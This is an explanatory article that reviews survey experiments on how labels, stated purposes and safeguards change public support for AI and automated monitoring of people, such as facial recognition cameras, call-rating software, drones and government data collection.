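# How the names given to AI monitoring powers affect public support for them

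## What a name can change, and how to tell

AI monitoring powers are legal or technical abilities to use automated systems to watch, identify, score or flag people. Police forces, employers, schools and technology companies hold such powers. These organisations tend to name their systems after a benefit such as safety, security, health or wellbeing, while critics call the same systems surveillance or spying. Opinion researchers have known for decades that changing a term can change people's survey answers, occasionally by a very large amount. Some of the public's support for a monitoring power may therefore depend on its name.

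The usual technical term for street cameras that identify passers-by is live facial recognition. Software measures each face that comes into view, compares it with a stored watchlist of faces the police want to find, and alerts an officer when the match is close enough. A city could present the same network to its residents as a public safety network, a security system, a community wellbeing programme or a surveillance network.

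A listener who hears "public safety" learns the hoped-for result, fewer people hurt or robbed, but not the means. The name would fit better street lighting just as well. "Security" is a little narrower because it implies a threat and somebody who guards against it, though they could be guarding the public, a building or the government. "Wellbeing" conveys almost nothing, and many listeners would not guess that the programme involves a camera. "Surveillance" is the closest description of the act because it means watching people, and it usually carries disapproval too. But even "surveillance" doesn't indicate that the software checks who people are, which distinguishes this network from an ordinary security camera. Listeners can't learn from any of these names who is on the watchlist, how often the software is wrong or how long the police keep the images.

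### Label, purpose, description, safeguard

A city might announce, "Our public safety network will help police find missing children by comparing the face of everyone who passes with a watchlist, and it will delete unmatched faces within a day." That sentence has four separable parts. The label, or short name of the system, is "public safety network." The stated purpose, or goal the speaker attaches to the system, is to find missing children. The description of what the system collects and does is that it compares every passing face with a watchlist. The safeguard, or limit on use, is that it deletes unmatched faces within a day.

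The parts can go wrong in different ways. An engineer can check the description against the machine. The safeguard is a rule, so officials can break or repeal it. A stated purpose may be sincere when announced but out of date two years later, when the police have begun to use the same cameras to look for people with unpaid fines (a spread usually called function creep). The label is the hardest part to prove wrong, because a term as vague as "public safety network" could describe nearly any police equipment.

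People who argue about names often fail to separate these parts. Suppose one pollster reads out the whole announcement, another asks only about "facial recognition surveillance", and the first finds support 30 points higher. The gap could come from the word "surveillance", or from the announcement's mention of missing children or its deletion rule, and nobody could tell which from these two polls alone.

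A wording-only effect is a change in support that comes from using a different term to convey the same facts. Researchers could test for one by changing only "public safety network" to "surveillance network" in the announcement. An emphasis effect is a change in support that comes from drawing attention to one consideration, and it may also involve new information. Adding or removing the mention of missing children would test for this effect.

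The difference matters for how one judges the public. Someone who backs the "safety" network but opposes the identical "surveillance" network holds two opinions about the same thing, whereas someone who starts to support the network after hearing about the deletion rule has learned something relevant and may be reasoning well. Emphasis also doesn't always make opinions more extreme. Kinder and Nelson (1990), in *Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, compared "framed" questions, which mentioned the rival arguments that politicians were using, with "stripped" questions that left the arguments out. The framed versions made it easier for people to express an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more extreme or stable.

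### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent to one of two or more wordings. With enough people, the groups will resemble each other in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause. We can't draw that conclusion by comparing two ordinary polls from different firms, because the firms may have reached different kinds of people, in different weeks, after different earlier questions.

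Researchers usually report the result in percentage points. If 60% approve under one wording and 50% under the other, the effect is 10 points. Around it sits a margin of error, which allows for the luck of who happened to land in each group. For a share *p* among *n* people, the conventional 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin for a gap between two groups combines both sources of luck:

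1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The margin of error for the difference between two groups is wider than the margin for either group alone. If a survey with an overall margin of 3.5 points is split into equal halves, the margin is about 5 points for each half and about 7 for the difference between them.

### The "welfare" finding

The best-known wording experiment in the United States is about welfare spending, not monitoring. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various public programs. Since 1984 they have asked one random part of the sample about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, reported that 64.7% of those who heard "assistance to the poor" in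 1985 said the country spent too little, against 19.3% of those who heard "welfare". The gap is 45 points, and with 762 and 719 people in the two groups, the formula above gives a margin of between 4 and 5 points.

The gap has lasted for decades. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 rounds of the survey, with about 29,300 respondents, and found an average difference of 43.7 points that never fell below 38 in any year. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) used 20,783 responses from 1986 to 2010 to test whether a few susceptible groups produced the whole result. It found that they did not, because the effect stayed statistically significant in subgroups as small as a fifth of the data. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, repeated the experiment online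 with 1,590 people and again found that "welfare" made respondents markedly more likely to say that spending was too high.

Smith found that most of the ten other pairs of terms in the same survey differed by much less than 40 points, so a change of name won't always have such a large effect. Answers for "national defense" and "the military, armaments, and defense" differed by only 0.7 points, which chance could explain, although the second phrase sounds much more warlike. The pair closest to policing was "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement". The first phrase drew 10.2 points more support for spending on average, but this is an emphasis effect, since the phrase includes a goal and the claim that crime is rising. Its advantage shrank from 12.3 points in 1994 to 4.6 in 2004. Crime fell over much of that period, and Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that the claim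 was false. "Law enforcement" may also have come to sound better, and Smith saw no easy way to decide between the two explanations.

Researchers disagree about whether the "welfare" effect is purely one of wording. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) treats "welfare" as another label for public assistance to the poor, as do most popular accounts. But Gregory Huber and Celia Paris found in 2013 that people associate different government programmes with "welfare" than with "assistance to the poor". *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances* (Doherty, Garbarski and Guzman Rivera, 2023) cites this result as an example of how some wording effects may arise because respondents believe they are being asked about different policies. If Huber and Paris are right, the two halves of the sample have been answering somewhat different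 questions for forty years.

A YouGov poll gives this second reading some support. *Government Welfare* (2024) asked a random half of 1,110 US adult citizens about government "welfare" and the other half about government "assistance". Both halves rated the amount going to the same named groups. For "people who are poor", 55% of the "welfare" half and 56% of the "assistance" half said the amount was not enough. YouGov found no significant difference on its other questions either. The margin of error on the gap was around 7 points, so the poll could have missed a small effect, but it could hardly have missed one of 40 points.

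The comparison is imperfect, because YouGov used an opt-in online panel and asked about 25 groups of recipients in a row, while the General Social Survey has one welfare question in a list of unrelated spending areas. Still, the most likely explanation is that most of the well-known gap comes from what people picture when they see the term alone, and that little of it remains once they are told who receives the money. If the same is true of monitoring powers, a label should affect support most in a headline or a one-line poll question, and least next to a plain description of the system.

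### Three routes from a name to an opinion

A name could change support through its pleasant or unpleasant associations. Smith found evidence of this for "welfare". Americans in the 1970s and 1980s gave "poor people" average scores between 71 and 77 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and "people on welfare" between 52 and 55. People who wanted less spent on welfare also tended to think their own taxes were too high, a pattern that did not hold for assistance to the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" made people think of waste, and perhaps bureaucracy.

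People associate different things with the same name, so an average effect can hide differences in how they respond. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* describes work in which Green and Kern found in 2012 that the "welfare" label affected Republicans more than Democrats. The evidence on race conflicts. In the 1984 and 1985 surveys, Smith found that racial attitudes predicted answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" equally well, and so rejected race as the explanation for the gap. Albertson and Jessee, who used a different measure, found a much stronger effect among people who scored high on racial resentment. "Surveillance" could divide people similarly, since it may remind some of secret police and others of a shop's security camera.

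A name could also work by suggesting a purpose. "Public safety" suggests that the cameras are there to prevent harm. How much a stated purpose affects support is uncertain, though. Doherty and colleagues asked 1,444 residents of Cook County, Illinois, about rules that forbid local police to enforce federal immigration law. One group read that the rules would encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, another read that they would show a commitment to inclusivity, and a control group read no reason. Neither reason detectably changed support, in the whole sample or among Democrats or Republicans. The study was large enough to detect an overall shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. Opinions on immigration and policing may be too firmly held for a brief reason to change them. Doherty and colleagues also point out that studies that find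 no effect are less likely to be published, so published research probably overstates the effect of wording.

Finally, a name could suggest how many people the power affects. Huber and Paris make a similar point about programmes. Americans have fairly definite ideas of what "welfare" covers. American Compass' *Even among Republicans, few can identify major areas* reports that large majorities in every party count cash aid for poor families and food assistance as welfare. A listener may likewise take "security" to mean that the cameras look for a few suspects, and "surveillance" to mean that they scan everybody. Both beliefs are partly right for the camera network described above, because the software scans everybody to find a few suspects.

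A name can change support for a monitoring power by leading people to guess wrongly about its purpose or scope, or through the associations it carries. An experiment can distinguish these by showing two groups different names but the same full description of the system. If the difference in support disappears, people had been using the names to guess at missing facts, and a better description can correct them. If it remains, the names' associations are causing it, and more information will not help much.

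### What it means to accept a power

Acceptance here means a person's willingness to let a monitoring power exist and operate. Surveys measure one sign of it: respondents tell a stranger or a screen "yes" or "somewhat support", and lose nothing by saying so. These answers can misrepresent even the respondents' opinions, because people adjust what they say towards what sounds respectable. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the example of respondents with sexist attitudes, who may be reluctant to say openly that they prefer male immigrants. A resident might be similarly reluctant to speak against cameras that protect children.

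Voting for a power differs from approving of it in a survey. A ballot paper or party programme combines the cameras with their price, their sponsors and many other matters, and a voter usually hears from opponents first. Complying doesn't necessarily show approval either, since a commuter may walk past the cameras every morning only because the station has one entrance. A lack of resistance may be even weaker evidence of support, because people don't protest or sue over a system they have never heard of. A 10-point effect in a survey is therefore only a change in stated approval. It could disappear in a real campaign, where both sides repeat their own names for the power, but it could also matter a good deal if officials cite the poll as a mandate.

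An experiment that changes a single word comes closest to isolating the effect of a name, though the two groups may not imagine the same system. When researchers add a purpose or a safeguard to the question, as the Pew Research Center did in 2013 when asking about US government data collection, they can measure how the addition affects support but cannot attribute the result to a name. Telling respondents what a system does, or letting them hear the opposing view, indicates how long a first impression lasts. Rival polls on the same system show how much the answers can vary, but not which difference between the polls caused the variation.

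Only the histories of real programmes provide evidence about votes, budgets and protests, not just stated approval. The Pentagon's Total Information Awareness project, for instance, became Terrorism Information Awareness in 2003. But that name was not assigned at random, and a programme renamed during a public fight usually changes its rules, managers or budget in the same months, so the effect of the name is hard to isolate.

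## Experiments that change only the word

Psychologists have swapped single terms in descriptions of torture, bribery, workplace software and drones. Milder terms made bad acts seem less bad. Changing the software's name clearly affected how fair people thought it was when it judged employees, but made little difference when it assigned maintenance jobs. Changing the drone's name barely affected support. The workplace software is an AI monitoring power, since it rates call-centre staff by analysing their calls, and some of the drones look for crime, but most of this work is not about monitoring.

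### Mild words for blunt acts

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the words used for an act change what people think of it. The researchers wrote pairs of statements that differed only in whether they used a mild term, such as "enhanced interrogation", or a blunt one, such as "torture". People judged the acts more favourably when they read the mild term.

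*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes four studies with a total of 1,906 US residents. Participants read about fictional people, such as Emily, who worked at either a "slaughterhouse" or a "meat processing plant". In two studies, they rated how much they agreed with the act, how true and how deceptive the statement about it was, and whether the statement was strictly speaking a lie. In another, participants rated how trustworthy and moral the speaker seemed and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the last study, some participants also received a factual account of each event, while the others saw only the statement.

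Without those accounts, participants may have guessed at different facts. Someone who reads "meat processing plant" might picture a place that only packs sausages, and someone who reads "enhanced interrogation" may imagine nothing worse than long hours of questioning. When Walker and colleagues supplied the details, the effect of the terms shrank but did not disappear. The remaining effect seems to come from the wording alone, although a participant who skimmed the details would still have relied on the term to guess the facts.

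Participants judged both the mild and the blunt statements largely truthful, and they judged people who used them more trustworthy and moral than liars. But a speaker who says "enhanced interrogation" could be trusted more than a liar and still less than somebody who describes the act neutrally.

Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, compared politically charged terms with neutral descriptions of the same events. A speaker might say that a state had acted to "expand voting rights" or to "reduce election security", or say neutrally that it would "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Listeners rated speakers who used terms favored by the listener's own side as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than neutral speakers, and rated those who used the other side's terms as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. Democrats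 and Republicans also moved further apart in their opinions of the events when they read their own side's descriptions. If police cameras became as partisan an issue as voting rules, an official who said "public safety" and a campaigner who said "mass surveillance" might each look better to supporters and worse to opponents.

In Walker's first experiments, participants didn't know who was speaking or what the speaker stood to gain. Residents usually know that the police or the city council chose the name of a camera network, which could make them discount it. *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, an experiment on how companies describe their social responsibility practices, found that euphemisms worked even on people who considered firms hypocritical. Separate groups read euphemistic or plain versions of six scenarios, some ethical and some unethical. The euphemisms made good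 conduct look better and bad conduct look less bad. Most also made people more willing to say they would sign a petition for a practice, or less willing to say they would sign one against it. Saying they would sign is only a survey answer, but it is closer to political action than a rating of approval.

Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, found a similar pattern for bribery and fraud in studies with 3,081 people. Euphemisms made the wrongdoing seem less severe, which reduced people's desire to punish it. Prompting participants to translate the euphemism into plain terms weakened the effect but, like Walker's factual details, did not remove it. By analogy, a newspaper explaining that the "public safety network" is a surveillance system would undo only part of any advantage the official name had.

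Other one-word effects have failed to replicate. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe a study of registered Californian voters just before the 2008 presidential election. Some were asked how important it was "to be a voter", and others how important it was "to vote". Turnout was 95.5% in the "voter" group and 81.8% in the other, but other researchers could not later reproduce the difference. The euphemism findings are more reliable, at least in their direction, because three separate projects found the same direction for quite different acts. However, all three measured opinions or intentions, while the voting study measured what people did.

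### Six names for software that rates employees

Journalists, lawmakers and researchers use many terms for software that makes or supports decisions about people. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) first tested what ten of these terms bring to mind. They showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one term with no description of any system and asked them to rate its properties from 1 to 5.

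The ratings differed widely between terms. "Computer" scored 4.34 for familiarity, "artificial intelligence" 2.98 and "sophisticated statistical model" 2.29. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity ratings and 36% in how tangible the thing seemed, but less for capability (18%), controllability and human-likeness (14% each) and complexity (11%). Participants rated "artificial intelligence" the most human-like of the ten terms, at 2.39 against 1.65 for "computer". A desktop computer is more familiar than a statistical model, so participants may have pictured different objects and rated each correctly.

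The same participants also compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, including identifying faces, evaluating job interviews and predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. People thought systems were better than humans at identifying faces and worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led participants to treat every term as "not a human", but they did not test this.

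Their second experiment, with 622 people, described what the software did. In one version, an employee works at a customer service centre, and the software evaluates his performance by analysing the content and tone of his recorded calls. In the other, he works in a factory, and the software assigns him a machine part to check and maintain. Each participant read one version, with one of six terms for the software or with "a manager" in its place. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the arrangement was and how much they trusted the quality of the decision. The table gives the average scores, along with the capability ratings from the first experiment.

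| Term | Capability (1–5) | Fairness, rating calls (1–7) | Trust, rating calls (1–7) | Fairness, assigning maintenance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 |
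| Manager (human) | – | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 |

When the software rated calls, people scored it 1.05 points higher for fairness if it was described as a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence". The margin of error on that gap is wide, at about 0.7 points, because each group had only about 40 people. The gap in trust was 1.19 points, with a margin of about 0.5. These are large effects for a change of name, but they are the widest gaps among fifteen pairs of terms, so chance has probably enlarged them. "Algorithm" also did significantly better than "artificial intelligence" on both measures, while "computer program" and "automated system" did not.

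Participants rated "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" the two most capable terms and the two least fair, while they rated "sophisticated statistical model" the least capable and the most fair. An employer that advertises its call monitoring as "AI-powered" may therefore make staff more suspicious of it. Langer and colleagues did not test the link between capability and fairness, however, and six terms are too few to establish one. "Sophisticated statistical model" may have seemed fairer for another reason, such as because it suggested consistency or because few participants had a clear idea of what it was.

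Even under the best-rated name, the monitoring scored only about the middle of the fairness scale, 1.75 points below a human manager who did the same job. The software's task also affected fairness scores more than its name did. The score for "artificial intelligence" was 2.62 points higher when the software assigned maintenance work than when it rated calls. In the maintenance version, the terms differed by at most 0.35 points on fairness, and "sophisticated statistical model" scored lowest, so its advantage in the call-rating version didn't carry over.

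Two features of the study limit its usefulness to employers. Langer and colleagues excluded participants who could not recall which term they had read, so the results describe people who noticed the name. Staff who skim a notice about call monitoring might react less. Participants also answered seven specific questions about the procedure, such as whether it was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The terms made no significant difference to the average of those answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that small effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Alternatively, the specific questions may have made people think more about the procedure and less about the word.

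### "Drone" and its alternatives

Some people in the drone industry have tried to persuade American journalists to stop using the word "drone", because they fear it reminds the public of military strikes. PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested whether the word reduces public support. In 2014 and 2015 they surveyed 877 Americans who did paid tasks online. Each participant read a brief definition of the technology and then a scenario in which an organisation was investigating uses for a "drone", an "aerial robot", an "unmanned aerial vehicle" or an "unmanned aerial system". The scenarios also varied the purpose, the user (government or a private company) and how much computers controlled the flight. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

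The term used for the drones had no significant effect on support, but their purpose had a large effect. Support was 1.36 points lower for drones used to look for or prevent illegal activity than for drones used to find or protect natural resources, for instance by sampling water. Support was 0.26 points higher for government use than for business use.

The crime-fighting drones belonged to an "Institute of Public Safety and Security" or a "Public Safety and Security Research Unit", so the least popular scenario had a reassuring official name. The experiment can't show whether the name helped, because the drones' purpose changed along with it, but people still welcomed these drones less than the ones that sampled water.

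*Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019* (PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues, 2019) combined the first two samples with four more, about 7,260 people in total, and this time the term had a small effect. It explained 0.2% of the variation in support, compared with nearly 7% for the purpose. "Drone" was the most popular name, scoring 0.17 points higher than "unmanned aerial vehicle" and 0.16 higher than "unmanned aerial system". The two results are compatible because the estimates from the original 877 people had margins of error of about 0.3 points, too wide to detect so small a difference.

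Analyzed separately, only the 2018 and 2019 samples showed signs of the effect. Support for the technology when it was called a "drone" rose slightly over the years, so the public may have been warming to the word. But a formal test found no significant difference between the names in how support changed over time. The surveys had also switched from volunteers on an online task marketplace to nationally representative panels, which may have influenced the result.

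The word hardly changed support, but it changed what people worried about. In 2016, PytlikZillig and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,089 people to write down their hopes and concerns. Privacy came up in 52% of the answers about "drones", compared with 24% to 30% for the other three terms. People who read "drone" were also more likely to mention deliberate misuse (31%, compared with 17% to 25%). But they were less likely to worry about unreliability (11%, compared with 28% to 30%), and more of them hoped for useful services such as deliveries.

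The good and bad associations may have cancelled each other out, though the report does not test this. It does show that associations predict support poorly. A researcher who asked only about concerns would have concluded that "drone" was a damaging name. Similarly, the word "surveillance" could make many more people think of privacy but barely reduce approval of a camera network, if it also made them think of burglars being caught.

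### Why the word mattered more in some experiments

Langer's fairness scale and the drone support scale both ran from 1 to 7. The widest gap between names was about 1 point for call-rating software and less than 0.2 for drones. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

One explanation is that people rely on a name when they know little else. It is the only explanation that any of these projects tested directly. When Walker and colleagues added factual details, the effect shrank. The explanation also fits the comparison of "welfare" polls, where the gap between terms nearly vanished once the questions named who received the money. It may also account for the small effect in the drone survey, where the scenarios gave a definition, a user, a purpose and an account of who controlled the aircraft,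 but no version withheld this information, so the survey can't show that it kept the effect small. Langer and colleagues expect that a statement about the software's accuracy would weaken the effect of its name, but they did not test this.

Another possible explanation is that some words carry a judgment. "Torture" implies that the act is wrong, while "unmanned aerial system" just sounds stiff. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study that measured how unpleasant several labels for people living in the United States without authorisation sounded, then tested the labels' effect. "Illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented aliens" sounded worse than "undocumented immigrants" and "noncitizens", and participants who read the worse-sounding labels reported colder feelings. However, the instructions asked for thoughts about "the term", so some participants may have been rating the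 phrase and not the people. Walker's experiments did not establish which property of a euphemism produces its effect, and the more pleasant emotions it evokes are only one possibility.

A new name may also do less to make something seem better or worse when people already know what it is. More than nine in ten participants in the early drone surveys had heard of drones. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?*, a pair of preregistered studies by an animal advocacy research group, also fits this explanation. Questions that said "pig" and "cow" instead of "pork" and "beef" did not significantly change how many people reported eating the meat, or how far they agreed with statements about animal welfare. Presumably everybody already knew where pork comes from. Neither project compared familiar with unfamiliar things, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a name should affect support more for a new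 system, such as software that scores the tone of employees' voices, than for an ordinary security camera.

The last explanation is that a name's effect depends on how people already feel about the practice. Langer and colleagues tested whether a term's effect depends on the task and found that it did for "sophisticated statistical model", but they did not test why. They suggest that people expect software to schedule maintenance but are surprised when it judges a colleague's performance, so they look more closely at the information they have, including the name. If so, names would matter most for the monitoring powers that people find most objectionable. The drone surveys do not clearly support this idea, since the term had almost no effect on average even though a large share of the scenarios involved drones that searched for crime.

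## Experiments that add a purpose or a safeguard

In the drone surveys, the purpose of the aircraft affected support far more than their name did. A purpose or a safeguard gives people a claim to evaluate, so it could reasonably affect their opinions more than a synonym does. Experiments on government data collection and traffic cameras found effects of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. But some experiments on police AI found no average effect, even for facts that ought to matter a good deal.

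### One programme, sixteen descriptions

In June 2013, newspapers published leaked information about the US government's telephone and internet surveillance. A survey by the Pew Research Center and the *Washington Post* then found broad support for the programme, while a Gallup survey a few days later found more disapproval than approval. In both surveys, the pollsters had tried to describe the programme neutrally. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports an experiment that tested how much the description affected support.

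Interviewers telephoned 2,002 adults in July 2013 and asked whether they would favour or oppose the government collecting certain information. Four features of the question varied, and each had two versions:

- The programme covered either phone calls or e-mails.
- It collected either the content of these messages or only data about them, such as the date, time and phone numbers (often called metadata).
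- The interviewer either added that it had court approval or did not mention courts.
- The interviewer either added that it was part of anti-terrorism efforts or gave no purpose.

Four features with two versions each make 16 possible descriptions (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In this factorial design, every respondent helps to measure every effect. For example, about 1,000 people heard of court approval and about 1,000 did not, and both groups had the same mix of phone calls and e-mails, content and metadata, and stated and unstated purposes.

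Support was 12 points higher among people who were told about court approval, and 9 points higher among people who were told about the anti-terrorism purpose. The margin of error on each effect is about 4 points. Respondents also preferred collecting metadata to collecting content. Whether the programme covered phone calls or e-mails made almost no difference, so Pew merged those versions. That left eight descriptions with roughly 250 people each.

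The most popular of the eight was the collection of metadata, with court approval, as part of anti-terrorism efforts. It won 41% support. The least popular was the collection of content with no mention of courts or terrorism, at 16%. The margin on this 25-point gap is:

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59/250 + 0.16 × 0.84/250) ≈ 0.076

The true gap is therefore probably between 17 and 33 points. Pollsters usually weight their samples to match the population, which makes the margin of error somewhat wider, but it would have to more than triple before chance could explain the gap.

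The 25 points are the combined effect of three changes, so they overstate the effect of any single phrase. If the effects are additive, court approval and the anti-terrorism purpose together account for 21 points, and the switch from content to metadata accounts for the other 4. The 4-point figure is very rough because it depends on two groups of only 250 people.

The additions changed how many people opposed the programme, but opponents outnumbered supporters under all of these descriptions, and support was at most 41%. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to the anti-terrorism purpose, and all age groups responded similarly to court approval.

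Respondents may have taken "court approval" to mean a judge examining the evidence against each suspect, or a judge signing one order for the whole country. Only the second was possible for the programme in the question, which Pew Research Center described as covering "nearly all" calls or e-mails in the United States, so some respondents may have thought the check was stricter than it was. The experiment also compared a question that mentioned court approval with one that did not mention courts at all. People who heard no mention of a court may have assumed that one was involved anyway. If so, a question that explicitly ruled out court approval would have produced a larger gap in support.

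The same applies to the mention of terrorism. The programme had been in the news for a month, so many respondents probably knew its official purpose before the interviewer called, and the phrase only reminded them of it. The 9-point difference may therefore understate the effect of stating a purpose for a programme that nobody has heard of.

### "Would you favor" and "do you approve"

In another survey that July, Pew asked whether people approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to combat terrorism, and 50% approved while 44% disapproved. Approval was 9 points above the highest result in the experiment, although the question did not mention a court.

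Pew Research Center attributes the difference to the verb. Because some descriptions in the experiment might not fit the real programme, interviewers had to ask about a hypothetical one: "Would you favor or oppose the government collecting data…". The question in the other survey was about something the government was already doing.

People might be easier on an existing programme because they assume that somebody has already checked it, or because they see little point in objecting to something that has already happened. They may also worry that ending it would be risky, whereas rejecting a proposal keeps things as they are.

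However, Pew did not randomly assign the verb, and the two questions differed in other ways. People in the experiment heard that the government would collect information from "nearly all" calls or e-mails, whereas the approval question did not indicate the scale. "Nearly all" could easily have lowered support by several points. "Approve" also differs slightly in meaning from "favor", since someone can approve of a policy they would never have asked for. The comparison shows only that all these differences together changed support by at least 9 points, about as much as the anti-terrorism purpose did.

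If Pew's explanation is right, a city that polls residents before buying a camera network will find less support than one that polls them a year after installation, even if nobody has changed their mind about cameras. Officials in the second city might wrongly conclude that living with the cameras had increased support.

### The promise of security

Securitisation, a theory that the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s, explains why a purpose like fighting terrorism should be persuasive. They argued that "security" is something a speaker does to an issue, as well as a condition a country can be in. An official who calls an issue a security matter claims that it threatens the survival of something valuable and that ordinary rules are too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts the claim, the official gains permission for exceptional measures,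 such as secret data collection, that the public would otherwise reject. Because securitisation depends on the audience's agreement, the theory predicts that it will fail more often when the audience distrusts the speaker.

A 1997 experiment on civil liberties shows the general effect outside surveillance. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) describes how researchers showed people different news coverage of a planned rally by the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group. One version emphasised free speech and the other emphasised public safety, including the potential for violence. People who saw the public safety version were less willing to allow the rally.

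Antoine (2022), in *The power of a promise*, looked for a similar effect on support for surveillance, using survey answers from 22,443 people in 29 countries. The survey asked whether the government should be allowed to "monitor" e-mails and other online communication. It then said that some people think governments should be able to take certain measures "in the name of national security" while others disagree, and asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about anyone living in the country without their knowledge. Both questions used a four-point scale.

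On average, people were more favourable to the surveillance with the security justification. A third (33%) gave a more favourable answer to that question than to the one about e-mails, 47% gave the same answer to both, and 20% gave a less favourable one. Some of these differences must be noise, since people often choose neighbouring answers to similar questions on a four-point scale for no particular reason.

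Antoine compared countries on an index of liberal democracy, which is based on experts' ratings of elections, civil liberties and the courts. The security justification seemed to help more in countries with higher scores. People in Sweden and Norway were far more positive about surveillance when it came with this justification. In Hungary, India and Turkey, which score low on the index, people on average preferred surveillance with no justification.

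Antoine suggests that people in a democracy may take "national security" to mean defending the country against outsiders, while people in an autocracy may take it to mean defending the rulers against their critics. A citizen of an autocracy who hears the phrase may then suspect that the surveillance is aimed at people like them.

This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because the two questions differed in more than the mention of security. They covered different kinds of surveillance, and only the security question included the detail that the government would act without people's knowledge. A respondent in Turkey may have objected to the secrecy and ignored the justification. "Monitor" and "collect information" also had to be translated into every language, and the contrast between them may be sharper in some languages than in others.

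Antoine argues that such differences probably make the estimated effect too small, partly because people tend to have stronger opinions on specific questions than on general ones. But the differences could also make it too large. Many people would find it more intrusive for the government to read their e-mails than to "collect information", so the security question would have seemed milder to them even without the justification.

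The order of the questions creates another problem. Everybody answered the e-mail question first, and that answer could influence the second. Some people like to be consistent, while others who have just refused the government one power may feel they should grant it the next. The order did prevent the security phrase from influencing answers to the e-mail question.

Random assignment would have solved both problems. Researchers could have asked everybody about the secret collection of information, and added "in the name of national security" for a randomly chosen half. The type of surveillance, the secrecy and any earlier questions would have been the same for both groups, so only the justification could explain a difference in their answers. Antoine acknowledges that the survey cannot show cause and effect. Its 22,443 respondents make the averages precise, but a large sample doesn't remove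 a difference between the questions. Pew's experiment with 2,002 people is stronger evidence of the effect of a stated purpose, though only for one country in one unusual month.

Antoine also found that the security justification seemed to work about equally well on people who had voted for the governing parties and people who had not, and on the left and the right. This fits poorly with the idea that securitisation depends on trust in the speaker. However, a vote is a crude measure of trust, and respondents may have taken "the government" to mean politicians, the police or the intelligence services. The left-right result agrees with Pew's finding that Republicans and Democrats responded alike.

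Antoine also found that people who most disliked e-mail monitoring shifted the most towards acceptance when they reached the security question. The scale would produce some of this pattern by itself, because someone who gave the lowest of four answers to the first question could only give the same answer or a higher one to the second. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the justification persuades sceptics.

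### Traffic cameras as a remedy for racial profiling

Purposes other than security can also make surveillance more acceptable. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* (Ralph, Barajas and colleagues, 2022) tested an argument that some American campaigners make for speed cameras. A camera photographs every speeding car, whereas a police officer chooses whom to stop and may stop Black drivers more often. Cameras could therefore reduce racial profiling and tense roadside encounters.

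The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of US adults to read different messages. One group read that the camera programme was meant to reduce racial bias and minimise interactions with the police. A control group read a shorter description of how the cameras would work. Respondents then said whether they would vote to approve "traffic safety cameras" in their community, so every group saw the same reassuring name.

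Support for traffic cameras was 71% in the group that read about racial bias and 57% in the control group, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool to Limit Interactions With Police*. The control group had 377 people. If the other group was about as large, the margin of error on the 14-point gap is about 7 points.

The researchers found no backlash among white respondents, conservatives or people who approve of racial profiling, though an argument about racial justice might have put some of them off. According to *Don't Wokewash the Status Quo*, a Planetizen commentary on the study, the message raised support from 68% to 86% among Black respondents, from 64% to 88% among Hispanic respondents and from 49% to 66% among white respondents. A representative group of 377 would include only about 50 Black adults, so the differences between these three increases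 could easily be due to chance. Ralph and colleagues add that the message did not work for every group they examined, though it seemed to alienate none of them.

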